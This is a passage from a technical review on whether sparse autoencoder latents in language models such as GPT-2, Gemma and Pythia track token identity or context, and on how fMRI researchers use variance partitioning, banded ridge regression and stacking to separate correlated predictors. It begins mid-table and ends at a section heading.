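|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.4 | no | 12,847 | 4.4% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | no | 7,171 | 2.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | no | 4,227 | 1.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | yes | 364 | 0.12% |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | yes | 148 | 0.05% |

Cho and colleagues report percentages 12 times as high because they divide the count for all 12 layers by the number of latents in one layer.

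Requiring a whole word removes over 90 per cent of the latents that meet the other two criteria, even though a latent for a word piece tracks its token just as closely as a latent for a word. The gap criterion can also exclude pure token detectors. If the 20 places hold separate occurrences of a token, a latent that fires equally strongly on every occurrence has a gap of zero and doesn't qualify.

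Of the 364 latents, 331 are in layer 0 and 17 in layer 1. Layer 8 has only one, although Dooms and Wilhelm estimated that over a third of latents at that layer reconstruct single tokens. Cho and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 represents token identity at layer 0, before attention brings in context. But Bloom's dictionaries use the residual stream as it enters each layer, so at layer 0 the activation is only the token's embedding plus a vector for its position. Every latent there depends only on token and position, yet just 1.35 per cent meet the criteria. The others presumably respond to sets of tokens, word pieces or positions. A dictionary can therefore have few single-token latents and still contain no contextual meaning.

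Single-token latents seem to become rarer in larger models. By the main criteria, there were 364 in GPT-2, about 77 in the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and about 23 in the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B. Dictionary size may explain part of this decline. The GPT-2 dictionaries have 32 latents for every dimension of the activation, compared with 7 for Gemma 2 2B and fewer than 5 for Gemma 2 9B. In GPT-2, going from 4 latents per dimension to 32 nearly doubled the share of latents that met the criteria. That effect is too weak to explain the threefold drop between the two Gemma models, whose dictionaries have the same number of latents in each layer. However, two models are not enough to establish a trend.

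Many latents in a larger model are also token-bound by a looser measure. In tests that included Gemma 3 12B, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) found that 30 to 78 per cent of the latents most associated with reasoning had over half of their activity on 30 tokens.

The type of SAE appears to matter even more than the size of the model, though at least part of the measured difference comes from the test. Single-token latents were about 46 times as prevalent in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public SAEs for Gemma 2, as in Llama Scope, a set for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama Scope's developers converted their SAEs to a different activation function after training. Cho and colleagues note that this changes the distribution of latent values, on which the criteria depend. When they looked instead for latents whose direction lies close to one token's embedding,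 they found 2,872 in Llama Scope, all of which fired on the expected token at least once in the test texts.

The direction-based search cannot measure prevalence either, because it accepts at most 1 per cent of the latents in any layer. It accepted between 0.92 and 0.99 per cent in six of eight equally large SAEs for one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that the activation function makes little difference at that depth, but the percentages may be similar only because they are close to the 1 per cent limit.

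The search is more useful for finding latents to experiment on, because token latents affect the model's predictions even if they add little to a description of the text. Cho and colleagues subtracted each latent's contribution wherever it was active and measured how far the model's score for the token it tracks fell as the next token. In 178 of 208 layers tested, the score fell significantly more than when they subtracted other latents of similar strength. A direction close to a token's embedding may raise that token's score whatever its role, so they also ran nine tests with comparison latents that were equally close to an embedding. The difference remained in eight of them.

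### Networks with random weights

If a dictionary mostly reflects which tokens are in the text, it should look much the same for a network that has learned nothing. Bricken and colleagues tested this in 2023 by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer model and training a new dictionary. The new dictionary contained many single-token latents, for tokens such as "span", "file" and "nature". Other latents fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of broad contexts such as computer code, and the researchers could not make sense of them. They concluded that training had given the original model a richer structure than the token distribution alone could produce.

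Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the comparison on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the residual stream of five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model;
- the model as it was before any training;
- a model with every weight replaced by random noise of the same mean and variance as the trained weight matrix;
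- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place;
- a control, which was the trained model with a new random vector in place of the embedding each time a token occurred.

The control is the only case where a token lacks a consistent vector. Each of the three untrained networks uses the same starting vector for every occurrence of "small", even if that vector is random.

Like Cunningham and colleagues, Heap and colleagues had a language model describe each latent, but they scored the descriptions differently. The language model saw passages with certain tokens marked and judged from the description whether the latent fired on those tokens. The score is the probability that a correctly marked passage ranks above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5. For Pythia-6.9B, the trained and untrained networks had overlapping scores, while the control was near 0.5. Reconstruction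 measures were also broadly similar for trained and untrained networks. Scores for trained and untrained networks differed more in the smallest models, which fits the one-layer result.

Some of the descriptions make a token detector sound as if it tracks a broader concept. In a network with entirely random weights, one layer-20 latent was described as representing people or entities with authority over something. In all its strongest examples, it fired on the token "Stark", as in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Another random network had a latent described as "adjectives describing size" that fired on the word "small" in all its top examples. That description would score well because it correctly predicts that the latent fires on "small".

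A measure that does separate the networks is the entropy of a latent's activity over tokens. Let $p_t$ be the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token $t$, across the passages used to describe it. Then

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

The entropy is zero if all of a latent's activity falls on one token, and $\log n$ if it is spread equally over $n$ tokens. Average entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models. It was generally lower in the untrained networks and did not rise in the same way, so their latents remained tied to one or a few tokens.

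High entropy doesn't show that a latent tracks meaning, since the control had the highest entropy and its latents made no sense. Trained networks differed from untrained ones in having some latents with both high entropy and a high score, which responded to many different tokens and still fit their descriptions. Heap and colleagues found this when they plotted entropy against score for Pythia-6.9B. In the untrained networks, the more tokens a latent responded to, the worse its description worked. This relationship was weaker in the trained network.

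Entropy also doesn't reliably distinguish latents that use context from those that only track tokens. A latent that fires on "the" only in mathematics has zero entropy, just like one that fires on every "the", although the first depends on context. A latent that fires on "solved", "addressed" and "resolved" can have higher entropy than either without using any context. The measure covers only the passages that activate a latent most strongly, so it leaves out whatever the latent responds to more weakly.

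Heap and colleagues found that a high average score does not demonstrate that SAEs find more in trained models than in random ones. They do not claim that SAEs find nothing more.

### How frequency decides which patterns get a latent

Token latents are a predictable result of the way SAEs are trained. Suppose that whenever some pattern is present, the existing latents leave an error of length $e$, always in the same direction. A new latent of value $f$, with a direction of length 1 along that error, changes the loss at those positions from $e^2$ to $(e-f)^2 + \lambda f$. The best value is $f = e - \lambda/2$, provided $e$ is larger than $\lambda/2$. If the pattern is present at a fraction $p$ of positions, the average loss falls by

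$$p\left(e - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2$$

A topic that fills one text in 10,000 and a word that makes up one token in 10,000 have the same $p$. If the word changes the activation more than the topic does, a latent for the word lowers the loss more than a latent for the topic.

Dooms and Wilhelm emphasise how uneven these frequencies are. An SAE learns from the activation at every position, and each activation depends on the whole text so far. The last one or two tokens of a long text recur constantly, even though the full text hardly ever does. In OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, they counted about 2,000 short sequences that were potentially over a million times as common as others. If the last few tokens determine most of an activation, the SAE repeatedly receives nearly identical vectors for these sequences.

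An SAE that has memorised common tokens should reconstruct them more accurately and with fewer latents, and the RES-JB dictionaries fit this pattern. For single tokens at layers 5, 8 and 11, reconstruction error fell as token frequency rose. More frequent sequences also activated fewer latents. The correlation between frequency and error was weaker for token pairs, perhaps because common pairs consist of common tokens that the dictionary already covers. In later layers, more latents responded to common pairs than to single tokens. These findings are correlational, and a direct test would require training an SAE on text with the frequencies evened out.

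Cho and colleagues found that in layer 0 of GPT-2, only 5.7 per cent of single-token latents were for the thousand most frequent tokens, while 66.5 per cent were for tokens ranked between 1,000 and 10,000. This seems not to fit the idea that frequency alone determines which tokens get their own latents, since the most common words would then be the most likely to have them. The gap criterion may be responsible, because a very common word has so many occurrences that the two highest values are likely to be close together. Cho and colleagues suggest instead that function words such as "the" depend too much on context to have a latent of their own, but this cannot explain the result at layer 0, where the activation contains no context.

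### Feature absorption

A latent for one word can also take over part of a more general latent. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this feature absorption and trace it to the sparsity penalty. It occurs when one feature implies another, as "the word is 'short'" implies "the word starts with S".

Let $\mathbf{a}$ be the model's direction for "starts with S" and $\mathbf{b}$ its direction for whatever else is specific to "short". Suppose both have length 1 and are at right angles. On the word "short", the activation contains $\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b}$, and an SAE can rebuild this in two ways:

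- A latent for S and a latent for "short" both fire, each with value 1. The sparsity penalty is $\lambda(1+1) = 2\lambda$.
- One latent with direction $\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}$ fires alone. Its length is $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty is about $1.41\lambda$.

The reconstruction is perfect either way, so the loss is lower when the "short" latent represents both features and the S latent stays at zero. Limiting the number of active latents has a similar effect, because keeping the S latent at zero lets the SAE use another latent to represent something else.

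Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data made from four known features. When the features occurred independently, an SAE recovered all four exactly. When a specific feature occurred only together with a more general one, the general feature's latent stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present, and the direction of the specific feature's latent became the sum of both features' directions.

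The same pattern appeared in Gemma 2 2B. One latent in layer 3 seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.81. But it did not fire on "short", even though the model could spell the word and a linear probe detected its first letter. A latent for "short", "SHORT" and similar forms fired instead.

This "short" latent's cosine similarity with the probe's direction for S was only about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activation. Removing it hurt the model's ability to name the first letter far more than removing any other latent. When the researchers first took the probe's direction out of the latent, removing the rest had no significant effect. So a latent that looks like a plain token detector was supplying the information that the main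 latent appeared to represent.

Some latents divide without absorption. In one layer-0 dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found separate latents for tokens starting with lower-case "l" and with capital "L". Together these cover the letter, and the rule separating them is obvious. Absorption instead leaves exceptions that follow no visible rule. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, gives the example of a latent that fires on 95 per cent of tokens starting with S and misses an arbitrary 5 per cent.

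Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma 2 2B and some they trained on small Qwen and Llama models. It was more common in dictionaries with more latents and in those with fewer latents active at once. Their count is probably too low, because their test requires the general latents to be completely inactive and a single other latent to have by far the largest effect. The test also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. After that layer, attention has copied the letter to the position where the model gives its answer, so changing the original word's activation has little effect. *SAEBench* doesn't require an effect on the model's answer, so its version of the test can cover later layers.

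The standard test for absorption still uses first letters, as in *Tree SAE* (2026). Because the first letter is a property of the token itself, these experiments show one token-bound latent absorbing part of another. The same argument from the loss would apply to topics. "Photosynthesis" almost always occurs in text about plant biology, so an SAE could lower its loss by building the topic into that word's latent and keeping the topic latent inactive on the word. The word's latent would then carry part of the topic while still passing every test for a token detector.

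## How do fMRI researchers divide variance between correlated features?

The word "photosynthesis" often appears in text about plant biology, so it can be hard to tell whether a latent responds to the word or the topic. Vision researchers have a similar problem. Photographs of distant scenes often contain sky, buildings and a thin horizon, so a brain area that responds to distance will also seem to respond to all of those. Vision researchers usually address this with variance partitioning, which measures how much of a response only one group of features can predict and how much either of two groups can predict. In a language model, the low-level group is token identity, and the high-level group is labels for topics, word senses or other concepts.

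### Fitting each space alone and both together

Suppose a researcher wants to divide the variance of one latent between tokens ($T$) and concepts ($C$). This takes three regressions: one on the token indicators, one on the concept labels, and one on both sets of predictors together. Let $R^2_T$, $R^2_C$ and $R^2_{T+C}$ be the fractions of variance they explain in text not used for fitting. Then

$$
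\begin{aligned}
\text{unique to tokens} &= R^2_{T+C} - R^2_C \\
\text{unique to concepts} &= R^2_{T+C} - R^2_T \\
\text{shared} &= R^2_T + R^2_C - R^2_{T+C}
\end{aligned}
$$

The three parts add up to $R^2_{T+C}$. The token share is $R^2_T$, the part unique to tokens plus the shared part, so it includes variance that the topic could predict equally well.

In the earlier example with tokens A and B, each token occurred equally often in both contexts. Now suppose that three-quarters of A's occurrences are in the second context and three-quarters of B's are in the first. The four activations stay the same.

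| | Tokens spread evenly over contexts | Tokens tied to contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Token alone | 80% | 89% |
| Context alone | 20% | 57% |
| Both together | 100% | 100% |
| Unique to token | 80% | 43% |
| Unique to context | 20% | 11% |
| Shared | 0% | 46% |

The two columns use the same model but different text, so the parts depend on both the model and the text and are not properties of the model alone.

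The method is most useful when two feature spaces both predict a response well. *Voxelwise Encoding Models Show That Cerebellar Language Representations Are Highly Conceptual* gives the example of a voxel that both sounds and concepts predict. If half of the voxel's response depends on sound and half on concepts, each space explains unique variance. If all of it depends on something correlated with both, most of the variance is shared.

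Researchers still use the method. *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* (2026) applies the same three formulas to Llama 2 activations that predict brain responses, and *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) computes unique variance for groups of SAE latents. Schultheiß, Oota and colleagues (2025) describe it as one of two key methods. The other is the residual method, which first subtracts what one feature space predicts.

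Because lexical meaning depends only on the token, adding a label such as "animal" to the token indicators cannot improve the prediction, given enough data. The label's unique variance is then zero, and all the variance it explains is shared with the token indicators, so finding no unique variance for lexical meaning is not evidence that the model lacks it. With limited data, the label can still appear to add something. If "ocelot" occurs twice in the sample, its own average is unreliable, and the average for all animal words may give a better prediction.

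### More than two feature spaces

A researcher might also want to include position, the previous token and word sense. Each part of the explained variance then belongs to a particular set of feature spaces, namely those that can predict it. Each of $m$ spaces is either in the set or not, which gives $2^m$ sets, and leaving out the empty one gives $2^m - 1$ parts. Two spaces give 3 parts, three give 7 and five give 31. With three spaces, the part that A and B share but C cannot predict is

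$$R^2_{A+C} + R^2_{B+C} - R^2_C - R^2_{A+B+C}$$

Every combination of feature spaces needs its own regression, so $m$ spaces also require $2^m - 1$ regressions. In *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression*, Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues (2022) analysed brain responses with up to 22 feature spaces. Dividing the variance among all 22 this way would have required over four million regressions and produced as many parts to interpret.

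They fitted all the spaces in one model instead. Ordinary ridge regression uses one penalty for all weights, but the best penalty depends on how many features a space has, how they correlate and how well they predict. Banded ridge regression gives each space $\mathbf{X}_i$ its own penalty $\lambda_i$, and finds the weights $\mathbf{b}_i$ that minimise

$$\Big\lVert \mathbf{y} - \sum_i \mathbf{X}_i \mathbf{b}_i \Big\rVert^2 + \sum_i \lambda_i \lVert \mathbf{b}_i \rVert^2$$

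The researcher chooses the penalties by cross-validation, trying many combinations and keeping the one that best predicts held-out parts of the training data. Gallant Lab's *Fit a voxelwise encoding model with both WordNet and motion-energy features* uses an example with 1,705 object and action categories, 6,555 measures of motion and only 3,600 time points. The two feature spaces would differ more in size for a language model, where one might have 50,257 token indicators and the other a few dozen topics.

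If a feature space adds nothing to the others, cross-validation favours a very large penalty for it, which shrinks its weights almost to zero. Dupré la Tour and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which this prevented a wrong conclusion. Labels for the objects and actions in a film, used alone, significantly predicted responses in low-level visual areas, which wrongly suggested that these areas represented meaning. A joint banded fit with measures of motion removed the labels' contribution in those areas, and removed the motion measures' contribution in areas that respond to visual meaning. Both still contributed elsewhere.

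A list of topics alone would similarly predict a "photosynthesis" detector fairly well, and should drop out once the token indicators are in the model. But when two spaces predict a latent almost equally well, small differences in how reliably their weights can be estimated from the sample can decide which one remains. A space that drops out is redundant for prediction, but the latent may still represent it.

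To divide the explained variance after one joint fit, Dupré la Tour and colleagues adapted an older statistic, the product measure. The joint prediction $\hat{y}$ is a sum of sub-predictions $\hat{y}_j$, one from each feature space. If $y$ has a mean of zero, the variance explained by space $j$ is

$$R^2_j = \frac{\sum_t \hat{y}_j(t)\,\big(2y(t) - \hat{y}(t)\big)}{\sum_t y(t)^2}$$

Summing this over all the spaces replaces $\hat{y}_j$ with $\hat{y}$ and gives exactly the $R^2$ of the joint model, even on new data. There is no separate shared part, so variance that two spaces could both explain is assigned to whichever space the fitted model used to predict it.

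The product measure works for any prediction that is a sum of parts. The decoder Dooms and Wilhelm proposed adds a learned vector for the token to the contributions of the latents, so the measure could divide the decoder's explained variance between the token vector and the latents without further training.

The shares can be negative, however. In an example from Dupré la Tour and colleagues, $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ have length 1 and are at right angles, the features are $\mathbf{x}_1 = \mathbf{u} - \mathbf{v}$ and $\mathbf{x}_2 = -\mathbf{u} + 2\mathbf{v}$, and the target is $\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{v}$. The sum $\mathbf{x}_1 + \mathbf{x}_2$ predicts the target perfectly, but the formula gives $\mathbf{x}_1$ a share of −100 per cent and $\mathbf{x}_2$ a share of 200 per cent. The first feature points away from the target and helps only by cancelling the unwanted $\mathbf{u}$ in the second.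 Dupré la Tour and colleagues suggest removing or merging feature spaces when this happens on a large scale.

### Three explanations for the same brain areas

Lescroart, Stansbury and Gallant (2015), in *Fourier power, subjective distance, and object categories all provide plausible models*, used variance partitioning to study three brain areas that respond more strongly to places than to objects: the parahippocampal place area (PPA), the retrosplenial complex (RSC) and the occipital place area (OPA). Earlier studies had disagreed about whether these areas represent simple patterns of light and dark, the layout of a space, or the kinds of things in it.

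Four people looked at 1,386 photographs of natural scenes in the scanner. The researchers fitted their models to the responses to 1,260 of these and tested them on the other 126, which each person saw 12 times. They described every photograph in three ways:

- Fourier power, which measures how much fine and coarse detail an image has at each of four orientations, with one more number for the total;
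- distance to the main content, which three raters sorted into five ranges from under 2 feet to over 100 feet;
- object category, with 19 labels such as "sky", "furniture", "edifice" and "few humans".

They used ordinary least squares because a penalty on the weights makes the variance partition harder to interpret, and with at most 33 predictors they didn't need one.

Fourier power, distance and object category each predicted responses in PPA, OPA and RSC. Object category predicted best in PPA and OPA, but in RSC it did not differ significantly from distance. Variance partitioning showed that most of the variance explained by any one feature space was shared by all three, so comparing scores was not enough to conclude that these areas represent objects. Only object category explained any unique variance, and adding Fourier power and distance to it explained no more.

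The method gave the expected results in two areas that researchers understand better. In the primary visual cortex, which responds to contrast and edges, only Fourier power explained unique variance. In an area known for responding to faces, only object category did.

Features from different spaces were only weakly correlated overall, with an average absolute correlation of 0.11, though "sky" and one of the far distance ranges reached 0.39. To find out how such weak correlations could produce so much shared variance, Lescroart and colleagues simulated the responses of 761 voxels to the real photographs. Each feature space explained unique variance when the simulated voxels had partly random weights, but most of the variance was shared when they had the weights estimated from the scene areas. Correlated features therefore produce shared variance mainly in voxels that respond to those features,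 and the scene areas respond to sky, distance and fine horizontal detail.

Researchers have to partition variance separately for each latent, because a single corpus-wide correlation between tokens and topics would reveal little about any particular one. Tokens and topics should share almost no variance for a latent that fires on "the", but a lot for one that fires on "photosynthesis".

Given this result, the scene areas could represent only distance, only objects, only Fourier power, or all three. If they represented only distance, for example, the object and Fourier power spaces would still predict their responses, because both correlate with distance.

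The unique variance of object category shows only that 19 labels add something to nine measures of detail and five ranges of distance. An area that represented distance more finely than five ranges could produce the same result, since a label such as "furniture" or "edifice" carries extra information about how far away things are. A lack of unique variance also doesn't rule a property out. Nasr and Tootell had earlier found that PPA responds more strongly to horizontal and vertical edges than to diagonal ones, even in simple shapes with no scene. Lescroart and colleagues accept that their analysis may have counted a real effect of Fourier power as shared variance, and they conclude that there was no good basis for preferring any of the three explanations.

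For a latent, the equivalent finding would be that tokens and topics each predict its activation well, that most of the variance they explain is shared, and that topics explain a little that tokens don't. This wouldn't be enough to call it a topic latent, because the extra variance might come from the previous word, which also differs between topics and isn't included in token identity.

### When shared variance is negative

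Researchers often draw the variance explained by each feature as overlapping circles, with the shared variance in the overlap. Xiang, Mur and Diedrichsen (2025) argue in *Variance explained by different model components does not behave like a Venn diagram* that this picture is misleading, because shared variance can be negative and an area cannot.

Their example treats the target and two predictors as arrows, given by their coordinates:

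$$\mathbf{y} = (1, 0), \qquad \mathbf{x}_1 = \left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}, \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \mathbf{x}_2 = (0, 1)$$

The vectors $\mathbf{x}_1$, $\mathbf{x}_2$ and $\mathbf{y}$ all have length 1, so the variance a single predictor explains is the square of the cosine between it and the target. This is 0.5 for $\mathbf{x}_1$, which is at 45 degrees to $\mathbf{y}$, and 0 for $\mathbf{x}_2$, which is at right angles to it. But $\mathbf{y} = \sqrt{2}\,\mathbf{x}_1 - \mathbf{x}_2$, so the two together predict the target perfectly and $R^2$ is 1. The shared variance is therefore $0.5 + 0 - 1 = -0.5$. It is negative because $\mathbf{x}_2$ improves the fit by removing the part of $\mathbf{x}_1$ that is irrelevant to $\mathbf{y}$, an effect called suppression.

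The same numbers can arise with tokens. Suppose a latent responds only to topic, and a researcher scores each position for topic with a classifier, but technical words raise its scores in any text. The four combinations below are equally common.

| Word | Topic | Latent | Classifier's topic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| technical | biology | 1 | 2 |
| everyday | biology | 1 | 0 |
| technical | other | −1 | 0 |
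| everyday | other | −1 | −2 |

The topic score alone explains half of the latent's variance. The word alone explains none, since the latent averages zero for both kinds of word. Together they explain all of it, because subtracting 1 from the score for technical words and adding 1 for everyday words gives the latent's exact value. Because the tokens correct an error in the topic score, the formulas count 50 per cent of the variance as unique to tokens, although the latent's token share is zero.

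Xiang and colleagues point out that suppression occurs for half of all possible combinations of correlations between a target and two predictors. That doesn't mean it occurs in half of real studies, because some combinations are much more common than others in practice. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases* (2026) flags three analyses of a speech model as at risk of a related problem, in which a predictor's weight has the wrong sign. After fitting each predictor alone, the researchers attributed only one of the three to suppression. In *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations* (2025), the researchers warn that suppression probably inflated the unique variance of the networks they compared with their own. They concluded that those networks added very little, so correcting for the inflation would only strengthen their conclusion.

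Shared variance can also be exactly zero when the predictors overlap heavily. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the correlations of the two predictors with the target, and $r_{12}$ their correlation with each other. Xiang and colleagues show that the explained variances add up, as they would for unrelated predictors, whenever

$$r_{12} = \frac{2\,r_1 r_2}{r_1^2 + r_2^2}$$

If a concept predictor has a correlation of 0.6 with a latent and a token predictor has a correlation of 0.3, they separately explain 36 and 9 per cent of the latent's variance. How much of this variance is unique to each predictor and how much is shared depends on $r_{12}$, the correlation between the two predictors.

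| Correlation between the predictors | Both together | Unique to concept | Unique to token | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 36% | 9% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 27% | 0% | 9% |
| 0.8 | 45% | 36% | 9% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 66% | 57% | 30% | −21% |

Unrelated predictors give the same partition as predictors with a correlation of 0.8. As the correlation rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the part supposedly unique to the token grows from zero to 30 per cent. Anyone who reports a partition should therefore also report the correlation between the predictors, or between their predictions.

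Daube, Giordano and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitatively comparing predictive models with the Partial Information Decomposition*, explain such results by distinguishing redundancy from synergy. Redundancy is the information that either predictor could supply alone, and synergy is the information that only the two together can supply. Shared variance behaves like redundancy minus synergy, so it can be zero when both are absent or when both are large and cancel out. Unique variance also includes synergy, which explains how tokens could get 50 per cent in the topic-score example.

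They propose measuring the four quantities separately: redundancy, synergy and the unique information in each predictor. They tried this on magnetic recordings of brain activity during speech, using sound as the low-level space and phonetic features, which describe speech sounds, as the high-level one. Predictions from the sound's frequencies and how they changed over time were almost fully redundant with predictions from the phonetic features, and only the sound measures added unique information. An apparent response to phonetic categories could therefore have been a response to sound.

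### Negative contributions on new data

Overfitting can also produce negative values. Adding a feature space never worsens a least-squares fit on the data used for fitting, but it can worsen predictions on new data. Xiang and colleagues note that the added space then appears to explain a negative amount of variance.

This is a realistic danger for tokens because most vocabulary entries are rare. Suppose topics explain 20 per cent of a latent's variance on new text and tokens explain 10 per cent. With ample data, both together might explain 25 per cent, which leaves 15 per cent unique to topics, 5 per cent unique to tokens and 5 per cent shared. If the joint model overfits and explains only 15 per cent, the result is 5 per cent unique to topics, −5 per cent unique to tokens and 15 per cent shared. Overfitting has tripled the estimate of shared variance, which a researcher could mistake for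 a close relationship between tokens and topics.

Some researchers replace negative values of $R^2$ with zero, as in *Interpretable Embeddings of Speech Enhance and Explain Brain Encoding Performance* (2025). That would change nothing here, because none of the three scores (20, 10 and 15 per cent) is negative. Setting the −5 to zero instead would hide the warning and leave the shared part too large.

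Xiang and colleagues prefer to fit every combination of components and compare how well each accounts for the data. In a poster, they simulated data that contained only an interaction between two components. Comparing the full model with one that lacked the interaction failed to detect it, because the remaining components could reproduce its effect. Choosing the best combination for all participants together was more reliable, as was averaging over combinations, weighting each by its probability given the data. Interactions matter for language models too. Houghton and colleagues found a component for "walk" as a verb, beyond those for "walk" and for verbs in general, which is an interaction between a token and its grammatical role.

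### Stacking

Lin, Naselaris and colleagues (2024), in *Stacked regressions and structured variance partitioning for interpretable brain maps*, deal with overfitting by combining predictions instead of features. They fit a separate ridge regression for each feature space, and then take a weighted average of the predictions:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_j \alpha_j\, \hat{y}_j, \qquad \alpha_j \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j \alpha_j = 1$$

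They choose the weights $\alpha_j$ to minimise the squared error on data left out of the first fits. This stage estimates only one number per feature space, which limits overfitting. If one space is best on its own, it can get all the weight, so the combined score should be at least as good as the best single score, and unique variance should no longer be negative.

They tested this on recordings from people who viewed thousands of photographs. The feature spaces were seven layers of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, with 1,024 features each. In the 2,000 best-predicted voxels of one participant, stacking always did better than the best single layer, while a single regression on all the layers' features often did worse than that layer. In simulations, stacking usually estimated unique variance more accurately than the single regression, even in many cases where the regression predicted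 better overall. But the simulated responses were weighted averages of the kind stacking assumes, plus noise, which favours stacking. On the real data, banded ridge regression predicted about as well as stacking.

Stacking has trouble with responses that are sums of components from different feature spaces, because its weights sum to 1. In an example from Lin and colleagues, one feature space predicts $a + b$, another predicts $b + c$, and the voxel's response is $a + b + c$. If the three components are uncorrelated and have equal variance, each space alone explains two-thirds of the response variance, and the correct partition is one-third unique to each space and one-third shared. The best weighted average of the two predictions is $\tfrac{1}{2}a + b + \tfrac{1}{2}c$, which explains only five-sixths of the variance, so stacking gives one-sixth unique to each space and one-half shared.

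An activation that adds a token part to a context part would have this structure, so stacking could underestimate the variance unique to each part. Stacking also cannot subtract one prediction from another, so in the topic-score example it would explain only half of the latent's variance and give a shared variance of zero. The shared variance would no longer be negative because stacking would miss the combination that predicts the latent perfectly.

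### Feature spaces with a natural order

The layers of a network depend on one another, so each layer's unique variance is small and hard to interpret. Lin and colleagues use the order of the layers to ask fewer, more specific questions, and call this structured variance partitioning. They start with the first layer and add later ones until the combined model reaches 95 per cent of the score of the model with all layers. They also do this in reverse, starting with the last layer and adding earlier ones. The two stopping points give a range of layers for each voxel.

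The range was layers 1 to 3 in the primary visual cortex and only layers 6 and 7 in an area that responds to bodies. In PPA, one of the three areas in the dispute over scenes, it was layers 4 to 7, so PPA seems to respond to features of both intermediate and high complexity.

Lin and colleagues suggest a version for language with three feature spaces: the grammar of individual words, the meaning of individual words, and the meaning of the sentence. Sentence meaning depends on the other two, so the aim is to measure what it predicts beyond both. For a latent, the feature spaces could instead be increasingly long stretches of text: the current token, the last two tokens, the last three, and so on. The forward direction would show how much text is needed to predict the latent. The backward direction would be useless, since the longest stretch contains all the shorter ones.

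Whichever space comes first gets the shared variance. In the example where tokens are tied to contexts, putting the token first gives 89 per cent to the token and 11 to the context, while putting the context first gives 57 per cent to the context and 43 to the token. Putting tokens first is reasonable for measuring what context adds, but it assumes that the simpler explanation should get all the shared variance.

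### Breaking the correlation

The remaining approach is to change the stimuli. Lescroart and colleagues recommended searching large collections for natural images in which the features are less correlated. They advised against filtering features out of images, because the visual system can fill them back in, and against using artificial stimuli, because models built on these tend to predict responses to natural images poorly.

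Groen, Greene and colleagues (2018), in *Distinct contributions of functional and deep neural network features to representational similarity*, divided the variance in people's judgements of scene similarity among three descriptions of the scenes: the objects they contain, the actions people can carry out in them, and features from a late layer of AlexNet. They sampled repeatedly from a large database until they had 30 kinds of scene for which the correlations between the descriptions were only 0.23 to 0.26. The three descriptions shared 8.4 per cent of the explained variance, compared with 27.4 per cent in an earlier study of 311 kinds of scene.

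They also reanalysed the earlier study's judgements using only their 30 kinds of scene. The share unique to the network features rose from 7.1 to 28 per cent, although the judgements had not changed. In PPA, 71 per cent of the explained variance was unique to the network features and only 5 per cent to object labels. Lescroart and colleagues had found unique variance only for objects, but they had compared objects with much simpler alternatives.

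The choice of rival model matters just as much when the stimuli are well chosen. In a follow-up to the 2015 study, Gallant Lab's *Human scene-selective areas represent 3D configurations of surfaces* (2019) concluded that the scene areas represent the distance and orientation of large surfaces such as walls and floors. Shafer-Skelton, Brady and Serences (2026), in *A 2D Gabor-wavelet baseline model out-performs a 3D surface model*, found the opposite pattern with 300 photographs. Their low-level baseline measured the orientation and fineness of detail in each part of the image and correlated only weakly with the surface features. In all three scene areas, the baseline predicted responses better than the surface features, and only the baseline explained unique variance.

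The disagreement may arise because the 2019 study used videos but computed its baseline from still frames. Nearby surfaces move across the screen differently from distant ones, so the surface features may have predicted brain responses that were due to motion, which the baseline left out. Shafer-Skelton and colleagues don't conclude that the scene areas lack information about surfaces. A flat image conveys depth through orientation and detail, so a baseline made of them may also capture some of the information about surfaces.

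Token identity can fail as a baseline in both of these ways. It leaves out position and short word sequences, so researchers may credit concept labels with variance that those features predict. It also contains lexical meaning, so researchers can credit token identity with some of the variance they would call conceptual.

Correlations are easier to remove from text than from photographs, because a language model can easily process millions of passages. A researcher could sample occurrences so that each token is equally common in every topic, which would make tokens and topics unrelated and remove most of the shared variance. This would be difficult for words such as "photosynthesis", which hardly ever appear in natural text on tax law. Balancing the text also changes the token share, which for tokens A and B was 80 per cent with even frequencies and 89 per cent with uneven ones. The share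 from balanced text is better for comparing the effects of token and topic on the activation, but the share from ordinary text is the relevant one for an SAE, because SAEs train on ordinary text.

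## Should a nuisance be removed first or modelled jointly?

Variance partitioning keeps the nuisance variable in the model alongside the predictor of interest. The alternative is to subtract what the nuisance predicts and analyse what remains, as in training a dictionary on activations minus their token means. In ordinary least squares, the two procedures give the same answer as long as the researcher removes what the nuisance explains from the predictor of interest. Subtracting token means changes the activations instead, so the answers can differ.

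### The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem

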